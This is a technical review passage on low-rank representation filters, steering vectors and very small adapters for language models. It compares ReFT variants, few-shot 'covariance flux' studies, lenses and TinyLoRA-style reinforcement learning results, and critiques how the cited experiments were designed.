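The result for the decoder is convincing, and algebra helps explain it. With the decoder frozen, every output lies in the span of its r columns, which were trained for "positive" and "negative". Retraining the encoder can only move the state within that span, and it never produced a state that made the model answer "A" or "B".

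The test does not fully support the conclusion about the encoder. The labels "A" and "B" divide the reviews in the same way as "positive" and "negative", so an encoder that measured how strongly the state favours the word "positive" over the word "negative" would work equally well with the new labels. A harder test would freeze the encoder and retrain the decoder on a task that divides similar reviews differently, such as the five-point scale of SST-5.

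### Covariance flux and the link to few-shot prompts

The filter experiment uses only zero-shot prompts. Cho and colleagues also tested whether demonstrations have a similar effect in an unmodified model. They collected last-token states from few-shot prompts and computed two quantities for each layer.

Eccentricity is the share of the states' total variance that lies along their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. Covariance flux uses the rank-8 filter trained earlier at the same layer. It is the total variance of the states after that filter's linear part, divided by their total variance before it:

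covariance flux = tr Cov(DEh) / tr Cov(h).

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which for a covariance matrix is the total variance. The paper uses the sum of the singular values, which is the same number. The encoder bias does not affect the flux.

If the states have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 3 and 1, their eccentricity is 3/4. A filter that keeps only the first coordinate also gives a flux of 3/4, while one that keeps only the second gives 1/4. Eccentricity therefore measures how concentrated the states are, and flux measures whether they vary in directions that the filter passes on. Doubling the decoder quadruples the flux, so flux can exceed 1 and is not a true proportion. It is fair to compare different prompts with the same filter, but comparisons between layers are less reliable because each layer has its own filter.

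As the number of demonstrations grew, eccentricity and flux both rose in the middle and later layers, although on SST-2 eccentricity fell before it rose. In the later layers, flux followed accuracy closely and levelled off at the same point. Cho and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible by setting each head's output to zero in turn and measuring flux. They call a head a denoising head if flux falls without it. These heads overlap little with the induction heads, and through them the last token attends mainly to the query, not to the demonstrations. In Llama 3.2-1B with eight demonstrations, switching off all heads whose removal lowered flux by more than 5% cut average accuracy from 71.0% to 55.0%, while switching off the same number of random heads cut it to 67.3%. When the correct label was missing from the demonstrations, accuracy fell from 14.5% to 1.1% with the denoising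 heads off and to 10.7% with random heads off. The effect was weaker in Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct, where accuracy with randomly chosen demonstrations fell from 77.2% to 75.6% with the denoising heads off and was 77.3% with random heads off.

These results show that the heads matter, but flux can rise either because information is removed or because it is added. Suppose the states have a variance of 1 in the directions the filter keeps and 9 elsewhere, and that the filter leaves the kept directions unchanged. Flux is then 0.1. If demonstrations only add a variance of 8 in the kept directions, flux rises to 9/18, or 0.5, although nothing has been removed. Something like this may happen whenever a model becomes more confident in its answers, because the states for "positive" and "negative" move apart and the variance between them grows.

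How attention works also suggests a mixture of the two. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, October 2026) derives an exact formula for how demonstrations change the output of a single attention head. The formula matches the one for prefix tuning. The head's output changes from u to (1 − λ)u + λΔu, where λ is now the share of attention that falls on the demonstrations and Δu is the weighted average of what the head reads from them. Demonstrations therefore scale down the head's own output and also add a term. The scaling applies only to the head's contribution, not to the stream that receives it. Cho and colleagues similarly describe one of their denoising heads as amplifying what is relevant to the task, so that the rest becomes smaller by comparison.

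The effect of instructions is another reason for caution. On MR, telling Llama 3.2-1B to predict the sentiment raised accuracy from 0% to 42.2%, and naming the two labels raised it to 46.7%, but eccentricity and flux barely changed. Cho and colleagues infer that instructions work by a different mechanism. So by their own measures, accuracy can rise much of the way from 0% to 50% without any removal.

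### Countries and capitals

When the task was to name a country's capital, no filter achieved a lower loss than the unmodified Llama 3.2-1B with a zero-shot prompt. Cho and colleagues tried widths from 0 to 64 and then 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 at layers throughout the model. A low-rank filter did beat the zero-shot loss when the task was to name a person's profession, such as "Nurse" for Florence Nightingale. The researchers repeated both tests on three other models.

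Their explanation is that professions form clusters and capitals do not. Many people share a profession, so the model can discard what distinguishes one nurse from another and still answer correctly. Each capital belongs to one country, so the answer is enough to reconstruct the input, and they argue that this leaves no information to remove.

This explanation is limited, because even a one-to-one task can leave a lot of information to remove. To answer correctly, the model only has to track which country the prompt names, which takes less than 8 bits for about 200 countries. The last token's state may also hold the country's language, its continent, the spelling of its name and much else that the task doesn't need.

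A bottleneck cannot explain why training found nothing better with the widest filters. From r = 2,048 upwards, the filter can copy the state exactly. At layer 16, no attention layers remain above the filter, so the cut has no effect there and a perfect copy would reproduce the zero-shot loss.

Two other possible reasons are how the wide filters were initialized and how little training could change them. If they started from random numbers, as is usual, they initially scrambled the state. At a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam moves each number by roughly 0.03 at most over 256 updates, which may be too little to bring the filters close to the identity.

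The other reason is that the decoder may never have been trained to write the capitals it needed. If the test countries were absent from training, so were their capitals, because no two countries share one. With professions, the answer for a new name is usually a word that the decoder has already been trained to write. The two tasks therefore differ in whether the test answers are new as well as in whether the mapping is one-to-one. Testing the filter on countries it was trained on, or withholding some professions from training, would help to separate these explanations.

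Cho and colleagues could not obtain a useful linear filter for English-to-Chinese translation either. This adds to the doubt, because the task is not one-to-one (different English sentences can have the same translation) and eccentricity changed with the number of demonstrations much as it does in classification. They suggest that the outputs of such tasks lie on a curved surface, which a linear bottleneck cannot isolate, and propose nonlinear bottlenecks for future work.

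### Did removing information cause the gain?

The projection in the hypothesis keeps some directions of a state and deletes the others. The trained filter is less restricted, because its encoder and decoder are separate matrices. Suppose a state has three coordinates: the sentiment, something irrelevant, and the model's tendency to output "positive". Projecting the state (1, 5, 0) onto the first coordinate gives (1, 0, 0). A filter that reads the first coordinate and writes to the third gives (0, 0, 1). Both delete the irrelevant 5, but the second also moves the sentiment value to the coordinate that makes the model output "positive". Higher accuracy with such a filter could come from the deletion, the writing, or both.

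Cho and colleagues made two checks that the filter removes information. They first calculated how much of the states' variance lies outside the r directions in which the states vary most. This is their lower bound on what a filter of width r loses, and it was substantial. A narrow filter always discards some directions, but it loses information only if the states vary in them, and this calculation shows that they do.

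They then compared the encoder's directions with the 64 leading principal components of the states in Llama 3.2-1B. Only a small part of each direction lay in the space spanned by those components. This suggests that the filter ignores much of the directions in which the states vary most, but an untrained encoder would also produce a low figure. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions, projected onto that space, would keep about √(64/2,048), or 18%, of its length.

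Both checks test whether information is lost, but not whether losing it helps. The relabelling test addresses the question more directly, and in that test the decoder writes label words.

In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy by adding a single trained vector to the last token's state, leaving later attention intact. On SST-2 with Llama 3.1-8B, a vector at layer 0 reached 92.9%. The state at that point is again just the colon, which holds no information about the review, so the vector could not have removed any and must have worked by changing what the later layers did. In the study by Cho and colleagues, a filter at layer 0 could not have scored much above 50% in any model, because of the cut.

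The vectors averaged 83.5% over seven tasks when added at the middle layer, slightly above the score with eight demonstrations. One task was naming capitals, but the average doesn't show how well the vector did on it. What the vectors learned depended heavily on the answer words. A vector trained on one task with the labels "true", "maybe" and "false" scored 46.2% on another with the labels "true" and "false", and 1.3% or less on the remaining five. Yang and colleagues conclude that a vector's direction depends on the labels it has to promote.

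This shows that near-zero accuracy on zero-shot prompts can have a simpler remedy than cleaning up the state, but it does not rule out removal as a cause in the filter experiment. The vector relies on the later layers to find the answer, and the cut prevents them from doing so in that experiment.

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) provides separate evidence that few-shot states contain a low-dimensional subspace for the task. It identified one at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B in prompts about facts. Swapping the subspace's contents between prompts shifted the predictions towards the other prompt's relation. This subspace only has to specify which relation to apply, because the rest of the state still supplies the subject. The filter of Cho and colleagues has no residual path and no later access to the prompt, so its r numbers have to encode the answer itself. The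 two experiments may therefore have found different things.

A direct test of removal would stop the filter from adding anything to the state. If E has orthonormal rows, D = Eᵀ and there is no bias, the filter is a pure projection, and an increase in accuracy could not come from new label information. The opposite test would leave the cut and the state as they are and train only an added constant. One could also fix the encoder at random directions and train only the decoder, to see how much the choice of directions matters. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) includes a random-direction control for a different edit, which subtracts a chosen subspace from an otherwise intact state. Subtracting a subspace found by optimisation removed nearly all the benefit of the context on unfamiliar tasks, while subtracting random subspaces of the same rank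 had almost no effect.

Cho and colleagues designed their filter to study in-context learning and varied only its layer and width. They did not test adding a residual path, adding an activation function, or moving the bias from the encoder to the output, so their results can't be used to estimate how much any of these changes would affect accuracy.

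## Ablation studies that change one part of the filter

An ablation study removes or changes one part of a method and keeps the rest, so that any difference in the results comes from that part. In some of these studies on language models, filters whose edit depends on the state clearly beat constant vectors. In a toy classification task, constant vectors usually did better when training data were scarce. LoReFT differs from DiReFT in its subtraction and its orthonormal axes, and removing only one of these makes little difference. Limiting the rank during training reduces accuracy much less than cutting it afterwards, at least for modules that read a model's states. None of these studies moves the bias from the encoder to the output, or removes the residual path from a filter that steers a language model.

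### LoReFT against DiReFT

In 2024, *ReFT* compared its two filters with LoRA on four kinds of task. Most rows below give an average score over several datasets. The instruction row gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Task and model | LoReFT | DiReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 79.0 | 74.7 |
| Commonsense, LLaMA-13B | 83.3 | 82.2 | 80.5 |
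| Commonsense, Llama-2 7B | 81.8 | 80.9 | 77.6 |
| Commonsense, Llama-3 8B | 86.6 | 85.4 | 80.8 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 40.6 | 46.9 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 48.0 | 51.1 |
| Instructions, Llama-2 7B | 85.6 | 84.9 | 81.5 |
| GLUE, RoBERTa-base | 84.2 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| GLUE, RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 87.4 | 88.1 |

LoReFT scores 0.7 to 2.0 points higher than DiReFT in every row. Most of these comparisons change more than the formula, however, because the researchers tuned each filter's settings separately. On LLaMA-7B, they chose rank 8 for LoReFT and put one filter in each of the 32 layers, using it for both the first and last tokens of the prompt. For DiReFT, they chose rank 16 in only eight layers, with separate filters for the first and last tokens. Both setups have about 2.1 million trained parameters.

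The instruction test used the same settings for both filters, and their average scores over two runs differed by 0.75 points. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so the sampling error of a single score is more than one point. This test alone is not enough to conclude that LoReFT is better.

The LoRA scores come from earlier papers, whose researchers tuned LoRA in their own way. LoReFT also trained for longer on the commonsense questions, but it still reached 79.5% on LLaMA-7B with three epochs of training, the same number as in the earlier work, so the longer training does not explain its lead. However, the ranking of the methods depends on the set-up. In later tests by Adila and colleagues, ReFT did worse than LoRA on all four models.

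### Removing one term at a time

An appendix to *ReFT* compares variants of LoReFT's formula, but only on arithmetic, the hardest area for LoReFT. Every variant except DiReFT keeps the settings chosen for LoReFT. The scores are averages over four datasets and three runs.

| New state | Change from LoReFT | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | None | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | No subtraction | 42.9 | 49.3 |
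| h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b − W₂h) | Axes not orthonormal | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) | Neither feature (DiReFT, own settings) | 40.6 | 48.0 |
| h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | No learned reading Wh | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| h + Rᵀb | No reading of the state at all | 31.3 | 39.5 |

At equal rank, the first four formulas can represent exactly the same maps. In the second, for example, W can absorb the missing −R. Any difference in their results must therefore come from training. The subtraction changes where training starts. If W is small at first, LoReFT starts by nearly deleting its r directions, while the version without the subtraction starts close to the identity.

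Removing either the subtraction or the orthonormal axes changed the average score by at most 0.6 points, about the size of the variation between runs. DiReFT, which lacks both, scored 2.0 and 1.6 points lower than LoReFT. Perhaps the filter needs one of the two to train well, but DiReFT's different settings could also explain the drop. Running it with LoReFT's settings would have separated the two explanations. Settings clearly matter on these tasks, since cutting LoReFT's training from twelve epochs to three lowered its score on LLaMA-7B from 42.6 to 39.3, a larger drop than the one from replacing it with DiReFT.

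The last two rows are more informative. In the final row, Rᵀb is a constant vector that can take the same values at any rank. At r = 8, this variant trains 32,776 parameters per layer to set a 4,096-dimensional vector. It scored 11.3 points below LoReFT on the smaller model and 10.1 below on the larger one.

The variant in the row above it also subtracts Rh, so it replaces r coordinates of the state with constants. *ReFT* describes this variant as independent of the input, but the edit depends on the state because it removes the old coordinates. Subtracting Rh added 5.8 points on the 7B model and 7.9 on the 13B model, more than half of the gap between a constant vector and LoReFT. The learned term Wh added the remaining 5.5 and 2.2 points.

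Cho and colleagues left open whether removing information can itself improve a model's answers. The last two formulas differ only in the deletion, so removing a few directions did help here, compared with a constant vector trained under the same settings. Those settings may have suited the constant vector badly, though. Adila and colleagues chose a learning rate for each method and edited every token, and their constant vectors came within five points of full fine-tuning on average.

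AQuA, one of the four datasets, adds mostly noise on the smaller model. Its questions each have five answer choices, so guessing gives 20%, and LoReFT scored 21.4%. Without AQuA, removing the orthonormal axes lowers the score by 0.8 points on the 7B model and 0.7 on the 13B model, still much less than using a constant does.

### The same filters in graph networks

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Finetuning*, repeated the comparison with graph neural networks instead of language models. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation database, using each node's features and links. When the test data differ from the training data, a filter adjusts the hidden states of the nodes the frozen model is least certain about. There are no labels at that stage, so the filter is trained to reconstruct hidden node features and to make the predictions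 more confident.

The third filter in their ablation computes h + UVᵀh, which is DiReFT without its encoder bias. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Filter | cora | pubmed | citeseer | wikics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | 88.8 | 86.9 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| DiReFT | 87.1 | 83.7 | 74.5 | 76.9 |
| DiReFT without bias | 88.0 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 77.3 |

LoReFT led DiReFT by an average of 2.3 points, somewhat more than in the language models. On three of the four datasets, DiReFT fell behind Tent, an older method that adjusts a few of the network's own parameters to make its predictions more confident. As in the language models, the form of the filter can only affect training. The form may matter more here because the training objective is only a stand-in for accuracy, and two filters with the same training loss can classify the nodes differently.

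Zhang and colleagues credit LoReFT's orthogonal projection and its "residual design", by which they mean the subtraction of Rh. The table doesn't test the residual path, because all three filters add their edit to the original h. It also doesn't separate the effect of the subtraction from that of the orthonormal axes, because DiReFT lacks both.

The last two rows are the closest these studies come to testing a bias on its own. Removing the encoder bias raised accuracy on two datasets, lowered it on two, and raised the average by 0.2 points, which gives no evidence that the bias helps. The result could differ in a language model, especially if the filter has an activation function, because the encoder bias then sets the thresholds.

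### Bias position and the residual path

A direct test of bias position would compare two filters with the same rank, layers and training data, one with an encoder bias and one with an output bias. None of the studies here makes this comparison for a language model. LoReFT has an encoder bias, Houlsby and colleagues' adapters have both kinds, and the main filter of Adila and colleagues has neither. All of them work, but they differ in so many other ways that comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of the bias.

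Based on the algebra, an output bias should rarely matter much in a linear filter with a residual path. Without that path, the filter needs an output bias to keep most of the discarded directions at their usual values. An experiment that varied only the bias and kept the residual path could therefore miss the case where the bias matters most.

The residual path is also untested. Adila and colleagues use filters with one and Cho and colleagues do not, but the two studies also edit different tokens and layers. A fair comparison would edit the same tokens and layers in both versions. It would also need a separately tuned learning rate for each version, because only the filter with the residual path can start as the identity.

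### Constant and input-dependent edits

Two studies use a toy classification task to examine when a constant vector is enough. Each input has several attributes, and steering should change only some of them. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* introduces LoReSt, which adds a vector that depends linearly on the state, and gives an example in which no constant vector steers the network adequately. LoReSt did better than constant vectors when the space of states was constrained and when the task required a more complex transformation, but it needed more data than constant vectors on easy tasks. Layer normalization, which rescales each state, helped both methods considerably.

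Suppose a network stores a three-valued attribute as −1, 0 and 1 along one coordinate, and the aim is to give every state the middle value. The required shifts are +1, 0 and −1, so adding a constant cannot work, but a rank-one filter can overwrite the coordinate with 0. A constant works better for the highest value, because adding 2 to every state moves them all to 1 or beyond, which is enough if later layers treat any large value as the highest. However, the large shift may disturb other attributes if the network stores them along nearby directions.

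Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024), in *Steering Clear*, made such tasks harder by packing more features into the same number of dimensions, steering more attributes at once, and giving each attribute more possible values. Constant vectors did worse as the tasks became harder, but more expressive edits did worse only when there was too little data. With little data, constant vectors usually did best, however hard the task was. This makes sense because, at d = 2,048, a rank-8 filter has sixteen times as many parameters to learn as a constant vector.

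Neither study used a language model, and both modelled only discrete attributes. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) provide a comparison in three language models in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, which aims to stop models from answering in the wrong language. For each language and layer, they averaged the model's states over translated sentences and subtracted the average over all languages to get a language vector. To move an answer from a source language to a target language, they scaled the difference between the two languages' vectors to a fixed length and added it to the states of all tokens except the first.

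A second version adds a trained low-rank map. In the notation used here, with t and s for the target and source vectors and u for the fixed steering vector, it computes

h + u + B(A₁h + A₂t + A₃s).

They trained the map on 4,400 prompts and answers in 18 languages. One of their tests asks a question in one language and requests the answer in another, and an answer counts as correct only if it is also in the requested language. The results, in per cent, were:

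| Model and measure | No steering | Fixed vector | Vector and low-rank map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, right language | 33.1 | 93.7 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct answer | 16.6 | 25.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, right language | 58.0 | 88.1 | 90.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, correct answer | 27.8 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, right language | 35.7 | 76.1 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, correct answer | 17.9 | 27.4 | 29.4 |

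The language of the answers depends mostly on the fixed vector. In Llama, the map slightly lowered the share of answers in the right language but raised the share of correct answers by 15 points. It must therefore have changed the content of the answers, perhaps because it was trained on good responses to instructions. The other two models gained little accuracy from it.

The map's training data did not include three of the languages in this test (Basque, Swahili and Turkish). The map raised accuracy in all three with Llama but lowered it in all three with Qwen and Gemma. The largest drop was in Turkish with Gemma, from 35.6% to 24.5%, even though the share of answers in Turkish hardly changed. An input-dependent edit can therefore keep its intended effect in a new language while making the answers less accurate.

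This comparison does not isolate the effect of depending on the state, because Sterz and colleagues trained the map but computed the fixed vector from averages. Part of the map's output is also constant, because the terms A₂t and A₃s are fixed for a given pair of languages and act as an encoder bias. A trained constant for each language pair would be a better baseline, and it might account for some of the gain in Llama.

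### Limiting the rank before or after training

There are two ways to obtain a low-rank map. One is to train it at low rank from the start, and the other is to train an unrestricted map and keep only its largest singular values. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, compared the two for lenses, which read a model's states without steering it. A lens takes a state from the middle of the model, transforms it, and passes it straight to the final rescaling and the matrix that scores the vocabulary. Training makes the resulting prediction match the model's own final prediction. The transformation is

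h′ = (I + (α/r)BA)h + c,

so a lens has the same form as a linear filter with a residual path and an output bias, but its output never re-enters the model.

In GPT-2 small, where d = 768, they measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical. Averaged over twelve layers, it was:

| Rank of the trained part | Matrix entries, relative to full rank | Mean error |
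|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1% | 0.799 |
| 32 | 8.3% | 0.696 |
| 64 | 16.7% | 0.600 |
| 128 | 33.3% | 0.574 |
| 384 | 100% | 0.539 |
| Full | 100% | 0.543 |

Raising the rank to 64 gives most of the improvement. At the final layer, the error of a lens trained at rank 64 was within 7% of the full-rank error. When Pettyjohn and colleagues instead truncated the trained full-rank map to rank 64, the error rose by 54%. Projecting that map onto 64 random directions increased the error more than tenfold. The 7% gap is probably not meaningful, because the full-rank error itself ranged from 0.039 to 0.049 across three random seeds. The 54% increase from truncation is well above that variation, though it is only about 0.02 to 0.03 in absolute terms.

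Training at rank 64 gave nearly the same predictions as the full-rank map, even though the full-rank map was not close to low rank. The best rank-64 approximation of the map's difference from the identity retained only 59% of the sum of that difference's squared singular values, which on its own would suggest that rank 64 was far too small.

The explanation lies in what each procedure minimises. Let Δ be the unrestricted edit and C its low-rank replacement. Truncation picks the C that is closest to Δ as a matrix, which treats all directions of the state as equally important. The average squared error in the states is instead

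E‖(Δ − C)h‖² = tr[(Δ − C) S (Δ − C)ᵀ], with S = E[hhᵀ],

so an error in a direction counts only to the extent that real states have large coordinates there.

Suppose Δ is two-dimensional and multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, and that the coordinates are uncorrelated with mean squares of 0.01 and 4. Truncation to rank one keeps the larger factor, 3, and drops the second coordinate's edit, which gives an error of 1² × 4 = 4. Keeping the second coordinate's edit instead gives an error of 3² × 0.01 = 0.09. Training at rank one would favour the second solution because the training loss depends on the actual states.

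Some differences between states hardly affect the prediction that the rest of the model computes from them, so a trained map can ignore them. Training at low rank also adjusts the remaining directions to make up for the missing ones, whereas truncating a full-rank map leaves them unchanged. Training an unrestricted map does nothing to remove components that have little effect on the loss. The singular values of a full-rank solution can therefore greatly overstate the width that a filter needs. Estimates of r based on how full fine-tuning changes a model's weights or states may also be too high for the same reasons.

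How far this result transfers to steering is uncertain, because a lens only has to reproduce the model's existing prediction, while a steering filter has to change what the model does. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the components where a behaviour is easiest to read are not always the best places to intervene. Still, small ranks have often been enough for steering, including in the sweeps by Adila and colleagues on Winogrande and by Cho and colleagues on classification tasks. *ReFT* advises starting below rank 32, for example at rank 4, because higher ranks do not always help and probably converge more slowly. In its instruction test, halving LoReFT's rank lowered the win rate only from 85.6% to 84.1%.

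The graph experiments are of little help in choosing a rank. Accuracy rose with rank on citeseer, but for pubmed, Zhang and colleagues give the best rank as 4 in their text and 32 in their list of settings.

Replacing a trained edit with a single constant vector is more drastic than truncating it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) tried this on models fine-tuned with LoRA that had learned to use conclusions their training data implied but never stated. It found the main direction shared by LoRA's additions to the state at 20 tokens, then added a vector along that direction to the model without LoRA. At early layers the vector performed as well as LoRA, but its results varied more and it generalised less well. As with truncation, some of the loss may come from extracting the vector after training instead of training a constant directly.

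### A study in which removing the bottleneck worked best

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reached a different conclusion about bottlenecks. In this system, one language model answers questions about a text that it never sees. It receives only a hidden state from another model that has read the text, and a trained adapter converts this state into a series of vectors that take the place of input tokens. One of the two adapter designs is an MLP, which the researchers trained with three bottleneck widths and without a bottleneck:

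| Bottleneck width | Adapter parameters | Validation loss | Word overlap with reference answers (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 195 million | 1.6798 | 0.258 |
| 2,048 | 367 million | 1.6818 | 0.259 |
| 3,072 | 540 million | 1.6880 | 0.260 |
| None | 860 million | 1.6738 | 0.296 |

Of the basic adapters, the one without a bottleneck had the lowest loss, and the study suggests that compression may discard useful information. The evidence for this is weak. If lost information were the main problem, widening the bottleneck from 1,024 to 3,072 should have lowered the loss, but the loss rose slightly. Removing the bottleneck also gave the adapter more than four times as many parameters as the narrowest version. The best adapter overall used the other design, which is based on attention, and reached a loss of 1.6388 with 241 million parameters, but its answering model also had a different LoRA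 configuration from the basic version's.

The result does not contradict the findings on lenses. The study did not test low ranks, since its narrowest bottleneck is 128 times as wide as a rank-8 filter. The adapter also has no residual path, because it translates between the hidden states of one model and the input vectors of another. All the answering model's information about the text must pass through the adapter, and training includes reconstructing passages of up to 64 tokens. A lens keeps the whole state and uses its 64 directions only to correct it. The filter of Cho and colleagues also lacked a residual path, but two numbers were enough for a large gain because the model only had to choose between a few labels.

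## Very small adapters, their performance and contents

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, training one constant vector per layer often improves a model as much as retraining every weight. In one model with 7.6 billion parameters, training just 13 numbers achieved two thirds of the gain. Adapters this small can be inspected, and part of what they do is very simple, such as making an answer more likely to begin with the word "To". Their success doesn't mean that the new behaviour involves only a few directions of the state, or that training has found a mechanism the model already used.

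### One vector per layer

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained a steering vector after every block and froze everything else. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0 otherwise. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 blocks and states of 4,096 numbers, so its vectors contain 131,072 numbers in total, about 0.0016% of the model's size.

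They tested seven models on six sets of mathematics problems, most of them from competitions. The average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model | Untrained | Vectors only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
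| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

The vectors come within a point of full training on every model except Llama 3.1-8B, where they recover about 70% of the gain. The scores are averages over three evaluation runs of each trained model, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. The untrained scores also understate what the models could do. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.9% on MATH500, one of the six test sets, before training and 57.5% with the vectors. One constant vector per layer is very unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics, so the untrained model probably failed to give its answers in the required format.

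Small updates also save time during reinforcement learning, because the training program must repeatedly send new parameters to the program that writes the solutions. For Qwen2.5-14B, these transfers took 52 minutes over 314 steps with full training and 34 seconds with the vectors.

In a smaller test, Sinii and colleagues compared the vectors with rank-4 LoRA on the last matrix of every MLP. They trained four models on GSM8K or MATH and tested each on both. Averaged over the sixteen combinations, the vectors scored 1.5 points below full training and LoRA 0.7 points above it. The vectors did worst on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where they trailed full training by 4.2 to 6.6 points in all four combinations, while LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.6. The paper's conclusion that letting the edit depend on the token always closes the gap is a little too strong, since LoRA was still 3.1 points short when Llama 3.1-8B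 was trained and tested on MATH. Whether the edit needs to depend on the token also varies with the training data. In the main experiment, which used about 40,000 problems, the vectors did not trail full training on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

### How much information a reward carries

In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, researchers at that AI company argue that reinforcement learning needs little capacity because it supplies little information. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, however long the solution is. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the reward carries

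−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.47 bits at p = 0.9, and nothing if the model always succeeds or always fails. In supervised training, by contrast, every token of a worked solution carries information, namely minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A 300-token solution with an average of half a bit per token carries 150 bits.

One Thinking Machines experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 solutions each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-one LoRA module on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, which is more than enough if each can store at least one bit. Rank-one LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH. Thinking Machines chose Llama because Qwen models were pretrained on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to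 tell what reinforcement learning adds. A larger test with Qwen3-8B on harder problems gave similar learning curves at all ranks.

In supervised training on large sets of instructions and reasoning examples, by contrast, high-rank LoRA kept pace with full fine-tuning. Low-rank LoRA kept pace at first and then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the earlier it fell behind, as one would expect if an adapter runs out of capacity.

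Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give a second reason in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Worked solutions don't mark which tokens matter, so supervised training makes the model fit the phrasing along with the mathematics. In reinforcement learning, the phrasing varies between sampled solutions, so features unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out over many samples, while features that raise it accumulate.

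The number of bits in the rewards is an upper limit on what a model can learn from them, and the task may require far less. Morris and colleagues' smallest successful adapter stores 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits. Its training used 7,500 problems, four solutions per problem and three passes, for 90,000 rewards, so the adapter kept at most 208 of a possible 90,000 bits. The upper limit explains why 3 million parameters are enough, but the reason 208 bits are enough must have more to do with what the model could already do.

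### Thirteen trained numbers

An ordinary LoRA module cannot be this small, because even at rank one it needs a reading vector and a writing vector for each matrix. Morris and colleagues avoid this by taking the directions from the model itself. For each weight matrix W, they compute the singular value decomposition and keep the two directions that W stretches most, with their singular values. The new matrix is

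W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V come from the decomposition and each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and many weight matrices can share the same ones. They call the method TinyLoRA.

They trained several models on hard mathematics problems by reinforcement learning and averaged the accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Trained numbers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
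|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | – |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

An adapter of 196 numbers gives the Instruct model 87% of the gain from full training, but gives the Math model only 29%. The two models have the same size and architecture, so the difference probably comes from their earlier training. The Instruct model had already learned to follow instructions, which may have left less for the adapter to do.

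The paper's best-known result is on GSM8K alone, where training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training of 13 and 120 parameters reached only 83% and 84%. However, in the experiments on harder problems, the same model's GSM8K score before this training is given as 88.2%, a figure taken from earlier work, and training 13 parameters raises it only to 91.8%. The twelve-point difference between the two baselines suggests that the prompt or the scoring matters a great deal, so some of the gain from 76% to 91% may come from presenting answers in the expected way.

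Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the model and that training mainly changes the style of its answers, for example by making solutions longer. They found that larger models need fewer trained numbers to come close to full training, and that Qwen models need about a tenth as many as Llama models. With fewer than five trained numbers, Llama barely improved.

### When a constant is no longer enough

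The supervised runs of Morris and colleagues use a different loss from the reinforcement learning runs, and they train on the dataset's solutions instead of the model's own. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, help separate these two differences. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, then trained one vector per layer in the original model to imitate the teacher. By the bit-counting argument, imitation should need far more capacity because it supplies information at every token. Even so, the vectors recovered over 85% of the teacher's gain on most tasks, which covered mathematics, science, programming and following instructions.

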